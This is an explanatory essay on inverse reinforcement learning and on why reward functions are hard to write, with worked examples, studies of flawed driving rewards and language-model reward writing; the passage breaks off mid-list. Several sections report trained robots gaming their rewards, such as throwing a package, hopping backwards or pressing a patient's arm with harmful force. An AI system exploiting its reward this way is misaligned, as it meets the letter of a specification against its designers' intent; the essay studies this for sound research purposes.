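# Inverse reinforcement learning with constrained actions: why rewards are hard to specify and what this means for teaching by reward

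## How an agent infers a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from an agent's behaviour, the reward function that the agent is maximising. It inverts the older problem of reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions with numbers, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The reward function inferred through IRL is often given to a second agent to act on. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, describe an early and well-known case in which researchers recorded an expert helicopter pilot, inferred the pilot's preferences over 24 features, and used the resulting reward function to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

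Inferring a reward from behaviour is appealing because people can often show what they want more easily than they can score it. Abbeel and Ng use driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver trades off several things at once, and it is hard to write down exactly how much of one is worth how much of another. They therefore assumed that the driver maximises a weighted sum of known features, and had the learning program work from demonstrations. The demonstrator is the agent whose behaviour supplies the evidence. Much of the literature says "expert", which implies more skill than the demonstrator may have. The learner is the agent that infers a reward from that behaviour and then acts.

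### A walker and two routes

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken, not on how the agent got there. The example of a person walking home illustrates all five parts of an MDP.

The *states* are the situations the walker can be in: at the crossroads, on the street, in the park or at home. The *actions* are the street route and the park route, which have different effects only at the crossroads. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state. The street leads home in one step. The park path winds, so after each step in the park the walker is equally likely to still be there or to be home. Once home, the walker stays. The *reward function* R gives each state a number, which the walker collects for every step spent there, for example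 0 for the crossroads and the street, 0.6 for the park and 1 for home. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards. The value of home is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The street gives no reward but leads home in one step, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The park's value v satisfies v = 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.5v + 0.5 × 10), which gives about 9.27.

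At the crossroads, then, the park route is worth 0.9 × 9.27, or 8.35, and the street route 0.9 × 9, or 8.10. These are action values, usually written Q. An action's Q is what the agent gets by taking that action now and following the policy from then on. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q. This walker goes through the park, although it takes longer on average, because the pleasure of the park slightly outweighs the delay.

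### From the route back to the rewards

An observer knows the map, the routes and the winding path, but not the rewards. The observer sees the walker turn into the park and wants to know what the walker cares about. In Arora and Doshi's definition, the IRL problem starts from an MDP without its reward function and either the demonstrator's policy or a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The task is to find the reward function that best explains that policy or those trajectories.

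Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. A reward function does this if, in every state, following the policy is worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy. Checking single departures is enough, because if none of them improves on the policy in any state, no sequence of departures does either.

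Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, write the condition in the compact form that most later work uses:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a in A

Here π is the policy, A is the set of actions, and R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P_a is a table of transition probabilities for action a. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that the action takes the agent from state i to state j. P_π is the same kind of table, but each row uses the action the policy picks in that state. I is the identity matrix. The inequality has to hold in every row, that is, in every state.

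Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand the inverse in the middle as the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, in which each term covers one further step into the future. The entries of the inverse are therefore discounted counts of visits. A walker who starts in the park can expect 1.82 discounted visits to the park and 8.18 to home, while one who starts on the street can expect 1 to the street and 9 to home. Multiplying these counts by the rewards gives the value of each state. The first bracket then takes the expected value of the next state under the policy and subtracts the expected value of the next state under action a. The reward of the present state drops out because the agent collects it whatever it does next. Oh derives this step by step in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

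For the walker only the crossroads row says anything, since the two actions do the same thing everywhere else. It reads

1.82 R(park) − R(street) − 0.82 R(home) ≥ 0.

If the street has a reward of 0 and home has a reward of 1, the park's reward must be at least 0.45 to explain the walker's behaviour. The true reward of 0.6 meets this condition, but so does 6, so watching the walker gives only a lower bound on the park's reward.

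The threshold also depends on facts about the park that are unrelated to the walker's tastes. If the path crossed the park in a single step, the park would only have to be worth as much as the street, and the threshold would fall to 0. So the learner needs the right transition probabilities to infer anything about the reward from behaviour, and it often has to estimate them. Komanduru and Honorio show that the number of observations their method needs grows roughly as n² log(nk) for n states and k actions, provided some reward function makes the observed policy better than every alternative by a fixed margin.

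A reward of 0 in every state satisfies the condition whatever the demonstrator does, because the left side of the inequality is then 0. Every policy is optimal under this reward, so it doesn't explain the demonstrator's behaviour. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all states, because the visit counts in each row add up to the same total (10, for the walker) and the subtraction cancels them. Komanduru and Honorio allow for problems in which only the all-zero reward satisfies the condition, but this cannot happen when rewards are attached to states, because any constant reward also satisfies it. Ng and Russell already called this degeneracy a key issue. It is the extreme case of a wider ambiguity, in which many quite different rewards fit the same behaviour.

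### The comparison covers only the actions in the model

The condition must hold "for every action a in A", where A is whatever set of actions the modeller specified, so it compares the policy only with those actions.

Suppose a tram also runs from the crossroads to home in one step, and the walker still goes through the park. Taking the tram leads to a state worth 10 R(home), so for the park to be at least as good, R(park) must be at least R(home). If instead the street is closed and there is no tram, the park is the only way home. There is then no alternative to compare it with, so every reward function satisfies the condition, including one in which the walker detests the park.

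| Routes in the model | What a walk through the park requires | Lowest park reward that passes (street 0, home 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Park | Nothing | None: every number passes |
| Park, street | 1.82 R(park) ≥ R(street) + 0.82 R(home) | 0.45 |
| Park, street, tram | The same, and also R(park) ≥ R(home) | 1 |

The observed behaviour is the same in all three rows, but the alternatives the walker passed up differ. For a fixed observed policy, adding an action to the model can rule out reward functions but never admit new ones, and removing an action can only admit more. The true reward of 0.6 passes in the first two rows and fails in the third. It should fail there, because a walker with that reward would have taken the tram if one had been available.

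### A demonstrator who sometimes errs

Real demonstrators get distracted and take wrong turnings, and a single mistake makes the true reward fail the inequality. The usual remedy is a probabilistic approach. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines prior knowledge with evidence from the demonstrator's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions, rather than a list of those that satisfy the inequality.

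This needs a model of how likely each action is under each reward. The common choice is a demonstrator who is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better actions are likelier but not certain:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ that the model allows in state s. Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, given the reward R. β measures how reliable the demonstrator is. When β is 0, the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows, the demonstrator becomes nearly certain to choose the best action. The walker in the example chooses the park 62% of the time when β is 2 and 92% of the time when β is 10. The idea is old, but *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts it as the standard model.

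The agent updates its beliefs using Bayes' theorem. The probability of a reward function after an observation is proportional to its probability before, times the probability of the demonstrator's action under that reward function. For example, an agent might start with equal odds on two hypotheses: that the park is worth 0.6 to the walker, and that it is worth 0. At β = 2, the chance of a walk through the park is 62% under the first hypothesis and 19% under the second. Observing one such walk raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 77%, and observing a second raises it to 92%.

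The all-zero reward loses its advantage here because it makes the two routes equally good, and so gives the park route a probability of one half every time. Ten park walks in a row are more than eight times as likely under the 0.6 hypothesis. The ambiguity remains, since a great many rewards predict the park at least as well as 0.6 does, but the walks now count against a reward that would fit any behaviour.

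The inference still depends on the list of actions under this method, because the denominator sums over them. Adding the tram to the model lowers the probability of a park walk to 19% under the first hypothesis and 3% under the second. The same walk now raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 86% instead of 77%, because the walker has apparently turned down something better to be in the park.

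### Whose actions?

An MDP has only one set of actions, A, so it is easy to lose track of whose actions they are. At least three action sets matter when a learner infers a reward function from someone else's behaviour and then acts on it.

The demonstrator's choice set is the set of options the demonstrator could have chosen, and it shapes the demonstrator's behaviour. Zhang and Parkes count the available actions as part of the environment, alongside the states and the transitions. They mention a student who gets no chance to take part in class. An observer can't infer from that student's silence that the student is indifferent.

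The assumed choice set contains the options that the learner believes the demonstrator had. The inference uses this set, as A in Ng and Russell's condition and as the range of the sum in the Boltzmann formula. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) applies the same formula to whole choices, such as a complete demonstrated path, and uses separate symbols for the human's real options and the options the robot assumes. These two sets can differ without anyone noticing. For example, a learner would reject the true reward of 0.6 if it assumed the walker could have taken a tram that was not running.

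The learner's action set contains the actions the learner itself can take, and Freedman and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from the assumed choice set. It affects how the learner acts, not what the learner can infer from the walker's behaviour. Suppose a learner acts on the walker's true rewards. If it can take the tram, it does, and gets a value of 9.00 by those rewards, compared with the walker's 8.35. A wheeled robot with the same rewards that cannot enter the park takes the street and gets 8.10. Neither copies the walker, but each does as well by the walker's rewards as its own actions allow.

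That flexibility is the main argument for inferring a reward instead of simply copying the behaviour. Arora and Doshi, following Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem, argue that a reward function transfers better than a policy because a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while leaving the reward function as good as before. But a learner that departs from the demonstration whenever doing so earns more reward has only that reward to guide it. The claim to examine is therefore that the agent acts only as well as its reward is defined.

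The claim is false if it means that the reward numbers must be accurate. Arora and Doshi point out that rough rewards are enough in many domains, and that multiplying all the rewards by a positive factor, or adding a constant to them, leaves the best policy unchanged. They also note that two reward functions which agree almost everywhere can produce very different behaviour. They therefore discuss judging a learned reward by how much value the resulting policy loses, measured under the true reward. For example, the true park reward in the walker's choice of two routes is 0.6. A learner that infers 1.2 still picks the park and loses no value. A learner that infers 0.4, which is much closer to the true reward, takes the street and loses about 0.25.

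How good a definition has to be also depends on what the learner can do. If the learner that believes the park is worth 1.2 can take the tram, it still walks through the park, because it rates the park above being home. It gets 8.35 when it could have had 9.00. The walker's behaviour was consistent with the value of 1.2, and the error was harmless with two routes. It reduced the learner's reward only when the learner had an action that the demonstrator lacked.

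## Why a task that people cannot explain is hard to write as a reward

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is worthwhile only if nobody can simply write the function down. Being unable to explain a task can mean several things, and only some of them make its reward hard to write. This weakens the usual argument for inferring rewards, which is that people do many things well without being able to explain them.

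### Four things a person may be unable to state

People may be unable to state the *steps* of a task. A cyclist, for example, stays upright by making many small corrections to the handlebars but could not list them. This alone does not make a reward hard to write, because a reward function contains no steps and the learner works out its own.

People may be unable to state the *standard* that separates a good result from a bad one. Passengers want a comfortable ride, but a program can score comfort only if someone defines it in terms of quantities the program can measure, such as acceleration.

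Many tasks have several aims, and people may be unable to state the *weights*, or how much of one aim is worth how much of another. A passenger may care about both comfort and punctuality but not know how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid one hard stop. A reward function adds the aims up into a single number, so it includes weights even if its author never thought about them.

Finally, people may be unable to judge a result even when they can see it. Most patients, for example, cannot tell whether a surgeon has operated well. People in this position have no standard to apply, unlike those who can apply a standard but cannot state it.

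| Task, and the person asked | Steps | Standard | Weights | Judging a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at chess: a beginner who knows the rules | Cannot state | Can state: checkmate | None needed | Easy |
| Driving well: an experienced driver | Can state some | Can state some | Cannot state | Mostly easy |
| A simulated robot's backflip: a spectator | Cannot state | Can state roughly | Cannot state | Easy |
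| A robot scratching a patient's arm: someone watching a video | Can state roughly | Can state roughly | Cannot state | Hard, because force does not show |

### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of such gaps in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. Tacit knowledge, in this sense, is knowledge that a person uses but cannot put into words.

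The police can show a witness a collection of noses, mouths and hairlines, and the witness can choose among them until a fair likeness appears. Polanyi considered the objection that the witness can therefore tell what they know, given the right means. He answered that the witness still has to match the pictures against a remembered face, and cannot say how they do it. The method draws out much of the witness's knowledge by having them use it, without requiring them to state it. Several ways of obtaining a reward function work like this.

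Tacit knowledge can be in any of the four places. A reward function needs the witness's tacit knowledge, which is about a standard, but not the cyclist's, which is about steps. So to argue that a reward is hard to write by hand, one has to show that the standard or the weights are tacit, not just that the skill is. It is enough that the person writing the reward can't put them into words in the time available, even if someone could eventually.

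### The driving argument

Driving is the standard example. Ng and Russell mentioned "driving well" as a task whose designer may have only a rough idea of which reward would produce the desired behaviour. Abbeel and Ng listed some of the aims that a driver trades off: keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, staying away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holding a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They said they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write a reward function for driving. They added that the true aim may be easy to state in English, since drivers perhaps just want to be happy, but happiness is hard to express in terms of the positions and speeds of cars.

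According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to IRL, the designer of a driving reward would need to list every behaviour that matters, from stopping at red lights to staying off the pavement, and give each one a weight. This would mean deciding, for example, exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives a long list that includes progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. The paper also points out that the right weights differ between passengers, manufacturers, regulators and residents, and between regions with different driving cultures.

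Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A reward function has to fix the standard of success and the weights between competing aims, as numbers, for every situation the learner can reach.
2. For some tasks, people have the standard or the weights only as practical judgement, which they use in acting or in assessing results but cannot state.
3. So a reward function that they write for such a task will, in some situations, rank the outcomes differently from their own judgement.
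4. A learner that maximises the written reward will act on that ranking wherever doing so earns more.
5. So the learner will sometimes do things that the author of the reward did not want.

Step 3 does not strictly follow, because people can guess right. A guess at one weight may well be close enough, though ten good guesses in a row are less likely. Some errors also don't matter, as when the learner that overrated the park lost nothing while it had only the walker's two routes. The written reward will therefore probably be wrong in places, and some of those places will matter to a learner that can reach them. Better learning will not correct the errors that matter, because they are in the reward itself. DeepMind (2020) argues that when programs exploit loopholes in their instructions, the learning algorithm has done what it should and the fault lies in the specification of the task.

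The argument only partly supports IRL. Abbeel and Ng's method recovers the weights from demonstrations, but a person still has to list the features. If nobody lists passenger comfort, the method cannot give it a weight, however many demonstrations of good driving it uses.

### Checkmate

A serious objection to the driving argument is that a reward function specifies the result rather than the procedure, so its author does not need to be good at the task. For example, a beginner who knows the rules of chess can write a reward of 1 for checkmate and 0 for everything else. A program that maximises this reward can become far stronger than the beginner.

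Textbooks tell designers that a reward should communicate what they want achieved, not how. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) quotes this rule from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard text. Knox and colleagues found nearly the same advice in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, and condensed it into their own rule that designers should measure outcomes and let the learner work out how to achieve them.

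The objection is right about any task whose result a rule can check, such as a game, a puzzle, or a mathematical proof that a program can verify. It refutes the loose claim that nobody can reward a skill that nobody can explain, but not the argument above, whose first premise is about the standard and the weights. Checkmate is an unusually easy example because the rules of chess define the standard and there is only one aim to weigh.

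The objection fails when the way a result is reached is part of what makes it good. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a simulated humanoid robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it gently to a target. Under a reward function that an earlier automatic system had written, the robot got the package to the target by throwing it. A reward that checked only whether the package was at the target would accept the throw.

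A defender of the objection can fairly reply that manner is part of the result. An undamaged package and a low contact force are outcomes too, so the designer can add them to the reward. This often works, but each addition needs its own measurement and its own weight against speed and completion. After a few additions, the designer has the same problem as Abbeel and Ng's driver. The difficulty therefore depends on whether the designer can write a test that separates good from bad across everything the learner might do, not on whether the test covers result or manner.

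How well a reward defines a task depends on the learner's action set. A reward of 1 for a package at the target may fully define the task for a robot that can only push slowly. The same reward defines the task poorly for a robot that can throw, and the person who wrote it may not find this out until the robot throws a package. In chess, the rules limit both players to legal moves, which is partly why rewarding checkmate works so well.

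A robot can earn a high reward without behaving as people intended. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that write rewards automatically. Two of the researchers also watched videos of the resulting behaviour and rated whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own handwritten reward, and the raters found all 9 unnatural. Two raters from the research team are a small sample, but the team also scripted two policies by hand and found that a robot could earn a comparable score on the walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another simulation, a robot with a good score for scratching an itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough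 to cause severe pain.

### Recognising a backflip

People can easily recognise a backflip, but it is hard to define. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses this example to show how much expertise it takes to write a reward by hand. A first attempt might reward backward rotation, but a robot could earn that reward by rolling along the ground. A second might add height and an upright landing, but then someone has to decide how to weigh height against rotation.

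Paul Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by showing a person pairs of short clips of a simulated one-legged robot and asking which looked more like a backflip. A program fitted a reward function to the answers, and the robot trained on that function while the person compared new clips. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI, where some of the team worked, reported that the team had also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. The robot flipped under that reward too, but much less elegantly, so a person could write a reward for the task, but it missed the quality of the movement.

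The program that learned from the comparisons assumed that the chance of a person choosing clip A over clip B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R(A) is the total reward of everything in clip A. If the current reward function gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, it predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. If the person keeps choosing B, the program adjusts the function until its predictions fit. This is the Boltzmann formula for a demonstrator who has two options and a reliability β of 1. It has one great advantage over inferring a reward from a person's behaviour in the wild, because the researcher hands the person both options. The choice set is exactly two clips, and the learner doesn't have to guess what else the person could have chosen.

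Comparison also works for tasks that nobody can demonstrate, because it only needs a person who can tell good performance from bad. For example, nobody can show a one-legged robot a backflip by moving its joints in the right order. According to The Gradient, people can easily see whether a simulated creature is running properly, though specifying the controls that make it run is almost impossible.

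Learning a reward from people's comparisons requires them to tell which behavior is better, and they can't always do so. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on whether it had moved naturally (0.54). Their ratings of completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score for simple tabletop tasks, but only 0.36 for the robots that assist patients. The paper attributes the lower figure to quantities that are hard to see in a video, such as contact force. The standard in this case could be stated, but the raters lacked the information to apply it, and more comparisons of the same videos would not have supplied it.

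### What happens when experts write rewards

If the driving argument is right, handwritten rewards for driving should contain errors that the people who wrote them would reject as soon as they noticed them. Knox and colleagues looked for such errors in 19 publications on training driving programs by reinforcement learning. They examined 10 in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and could calculate the scores they needed for 9.

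In the simplest test, a car either drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination, or stays parked. Anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

Suppose, for example, that a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre of progress and subtracts 3 points for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes at the halfway point scores 5 − 3 = 2, while a parked car scores 0. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers the crashed car's score to −95, so the parked car correctly ranks higher. But this reward function is still very lenient, because a car that crashes once every 100 kilometres earns 100 points and loses 100, which gives it the same score as a parked car. To demand fewer than one crash per 100,000 kilometres, the designer would need a penalty of more than 100,000 points, which few people would choose as a first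 guess.

Knox and colleagues ran this second test as well. They write the score of a trip as G and look for the probability of success p at which a reward function is indifferent between driving and staying put:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

They used p to calculate the lowest acceptable number of kilometres per crash under each function. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is not a fair standard. Some designers might also defend a low penalty by arguing that a program that faces a high one early in training learns never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a low penalty and raise it to the true value as the driving improves.

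All of these researchers presumably knew that a crash is worse than a parked car, yet they wrote down weights that contradicted this. Only a direct comparison of two trips revealed the contradiction. This is good evidence for the third step of the driving argument, although it can't show how much of the error came from tacit knowledge and how much from nobody having done the calculation.

The review also found that the textbook advice to reward only results is hard to follow. In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward function clearly included hints about how to drive, such as points for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Designers add these hints because a learner that receives no reward until the end of a long drive has little guidance along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which behaviour is best. For example, a penalty for changing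 lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The racing game paper acknowledges that its cars did not take the best line, partly because they were rewarded for staying in the middle of the track.

Booth and colleagues instead gave people a task with no tacit standard. They recruited 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, from four American research universities. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It had 200 steps, and the goal was for it to spend as few of them hungry as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward function of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry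 or not and thirsty or not.

Participants could have used the goal itself as the reward function, giving 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 when it is. Every available algorithm could learn from this reward. Yet 97% of the participants added something else, and 53% wrote a reward function that did not encode the task. Most of the failures appeared only in harder layouts. When the food and water lay in adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions produced the right behaviour, but only 47% did when they lay in opposite corners.

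One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being hungry but not thirsty is fairly good, and being both is worst, and gave these situations rewards of 1, 0.3 and −1 respectively. Each number seems sensible as a grade for its situation, but a learner adds up rewards over time, so the best policy under this function is to stand at the water and drink forever. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants graded situations one at a time in this way, while only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate. Non-experts who reward a learner in real time have a similar habit.

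Trial and error did not solve the problem, though participants tried about four reward functions each on average. Of the 22 who tried more than one and submitted a function that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected an earlier version that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In one case, the rejected version kept an agent from hunger for about 138,000 of a million training steps, compared with about 1,000 for the chosen version. A designer who watches an agent learn sees how a reward function works with that agent, but the same function may work differently with another. In a separate computational test, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed the real task, then changed only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

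People also design rewards by trial and error outside the laboratory. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way, as did all eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues. However, the laboratory experiment covers only one toy task, and its bonus for cumulative performance gave participants some reason to prefer rewards that an agent learns from quickly.

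The experiment shows that rewards are hard to write, and it is often cited for this, but it doesn't support the argument from tacit knowledge. The participants knew the standard and had only one aim. They went wrong when they turned a goal they could state into numbers that a learner adds up. So there are at least two separate difficulties, stating the goal and turning it into numbers, and a designer who overcomes one may still run into the other.

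### Asking a language model to write the reward

Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to write reward functions as program code. The best-known system, Eureka, has a model write several candidate functions, trains a robot on each, keeps the best, and gives the model statistics from the training so that it can revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts 14 such systems into one framework. According to its summary of earlier work, reward functions from language models typically far surpass the ones that people write, but its own tests compare six of the systems only with each other.

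Whether that removes the difficulty depends on how a system decides which candidate is best. Eureka uses the benchmark's score, so a person has already written the standard, and the system searches for a reward that teaches an agent to meet it. This helps with the trouble Booth's participants had translating a standard into a reward, but not with a task whose standard nobody has managed to write.

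Lee and colleagues tried to do without the score. In their system, a model breaks a written instruction into subtasks, then reviews video of each trained robot to identify what went wrong. In the package task, an early version succeeded every time by leaning on the box with its torso. The model detected that the hands were hardly touching the box and rewrote the reward so that forward movement counted only with both hands in contact. On four humanoid tasks, the system's robots scored 0.70 out of 1 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the benchmark's handwritten rewards. Eureka's robots completed the tasks slightly more often. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, where there are fewer wrong ways to succeed, the gap in following instructions was smaller, with the system scoring 0.95 and Eureka 0.87.

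Another language model, GPT-4.1, gave those scores, so they show that two models broadly agreed on what the instruction meant. People might have judged differently. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives a reason for caution. Its team found a model scoring clips that did not show the relevant outcome, and noticed only because they looked at the clips themselves.

In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) present a system that writes two reward functions from a description, one for choosing the next subtask and one for carrying it out. This lets it handle instructions such as delivering all supplies of one type before starting on another, which a single reward based only on the current state and action cannot express in their setting. Thirty people, split between two tasks, watched videos and rated how well each agent followed the description,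 from 1 to 5. For the instruction about supplies, agents with two-level rewards averaged 4.76 and those with a single-level version averaged 2.42. For an instruction to chop vegetables in a certain order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. The raters had the written description in front of them, so the result shows that the system translated it faithfully. It does not show whether people could write such a description for a task they cannot explain, because an order such as "tomatoes, then onions, then lettuce" is easy to put into words.

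Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) compare stating what is wanted with recognising it more directly in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. They took simulated problems that already had a reward function, hid it, and asked a language model to write one from a description. They then measured how similarly the two functions ranked 500 simulated runs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In one problem, the aim was to dose insulin for a diabetic patient so as to minimise health risks. The model's function scored 0.16 with no description of the aim, and 0.21 with a very detailed description that another model had written while looking at the hidden code.

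Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then gave language models the same description, but instead of asking for a finished reward function, they had the models propose a short list of measurable features and answer a series of questions about which of two imagined outcomes was better. A program worked out the weights from the answers, and the resulting function scored 0.84. The model had the same information both times and did much better when it only had to compare. So some of the advantage of comparison does not come from human tacit knowledge, because choosing weights that work together is hard even for a system that has the aims in writing.

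Results varied by problem. In a traffic problem where the hidden reward measured only average speed, the model wrote a reward that matched it perfectly, working directly from the detailed description. When the hidden reward also included safe distances between cars, both methods did badly. All the answers in these experiments came from the hidden reward function or a language model, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can make sense of imagined outcomes, some of which are physically impossible.

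*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure that relies on people to design the reward. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters, so that "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost". The designer then picks something measurable to stand in for each objective, such as peak acceleration for the risk of collisions. Finally, people's comparisons between outcomes set the weights. Suppose a passenger prefers a 30-minute trip with one hard stop to a 25-minute trip with three. Two hard stops must then be worse for this passenger than five extra minutes, so one is worse than two and a half. The procedure picks each question so that the answer rules out roughly half of the remaining range of weights. If the answers are consistent, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

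| Method | What a person still supplies | What the program supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | A task description and a score that measures success | The reward code and its revisions |
| Lee and colleagues | A written instruction that covers the manner as well as the result | Subtasks, reward code, and judgements of video |
| Qian and colleagues | A description of the wanted behaviour, a list of subtasks, and rewards for completing them and the whole task | Extra rewards that encode the description |
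| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | A task description, plus either answers to comparisons or a written account of the aims | Features, questions and weights |
| Shi and Knox | Objectives, measurable stand-ins for them, and answers to comparisons | The choice of questions and the weights |

With these methods, people no longer have to supply the reward's numbers, but they still have to supply a score, a description or a series of judgements. Comparisons can help find weights that people can apply but not state. A missing aim is harder to fix this way, because a comparison can only set the weight of an aim that the reward already includes. If nobody had thought of contact force, the itch-scratching robot's reward would have left it out, however many questions the designer answered about the other aims.

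## When no reward function produces the intended behaviour

A larger crash penalty would have corrected how the driving rewards ranked crashed and parked cars. In other cases, no adjustment works, because no reward function of the kind the designer is using makes the intended behaviour the best one. Whether a suitable reward function exists depends on which inputs it can use and which environment it has to work in.

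### Staying put

Zhang and Parkes give, in a footnote, an example with two states. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other. Rewards depend only on the state, as they did for the walker. Suppose the states are two rooms and a guard robot should stay in whichever room it is in.

Moving only changes which room the robot is in from the next step onwards. For the robot to strictly prefer staying in whichever room it is in, the left room would have to be worth more than the right and the right more than the left, which is impossible. Equal rewards don't help, because they make every policy optimal and the robot may wander.

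For the same reason, no reward on states can make moving at every step strictly best in both rooms. With two rooms, such a reward can only express which room is better, so only two of the four policies can be strictly best in both rooms. One is to go to the left room and stay there, and the other is to do the same with the right room.

The problem disappears if the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. Suppose the robot gets 1 for staying in either room and 0 for moving. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Zhang and Parkes point out that the same method works for any policy if every state-action pair that matches the policy gets the same positive reward and the rest get nothing.

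To write such a reward function, the designer must already know the right action in every state, so the function is just the policy in a different notation. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) make a similar complaint about defining goals by behaviour, which leaves the agent little to work out for itself. Such a reward also transfers badly. If the building gets a third room, the reward gives the robot no guidance there until somebody adds to it.

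The impossibility matters less if the robot always starts in the left room. A higher reward for that room keeps it there, and what it would do in the right room makes no difference. Bowling and colleagues exclude preferences between policies that never lead to different outcomes. The guard robot's designer has a problem only if the robot can start in either room or someone can carry it between them.

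### Out one way and back the other

Rewards on state-action pairs have limits too. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but on nothing earlier. Almost all of reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards.

We need a definition of a task that doesn't refer to reward before we can ask which tasks such rewards can express. Abel and colleagues use three. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal and better than every policy outside the set. It can be a partial ordering of policies, in which the designer marks some as excellent, some as passable and some as bad, and leaves the rest unranked. Or it can be a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which can also cover how the agent reaches a goal and how long it takes. They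 prove that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can express.

Their main example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state. The agent may choose which action goes with which state. For instance, a walker who goes from home to the office and back every day can take a river path or a hill path each way. The walker dislikes taking the same path twice in a day but doesn't mind which one comes first. The state records only whether the walker is at home or at the office.

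Let a be the reward for leaving home by the river and b for leaving home by the hill. Let c be the reward for leaving the office by the river and d for leaving it by the hill. The four possible round trips are then worth

- river out, hill back: a + γd
- hill out, river back: b + γc
- river both ways: a + γc
- hill both ways: b + γd

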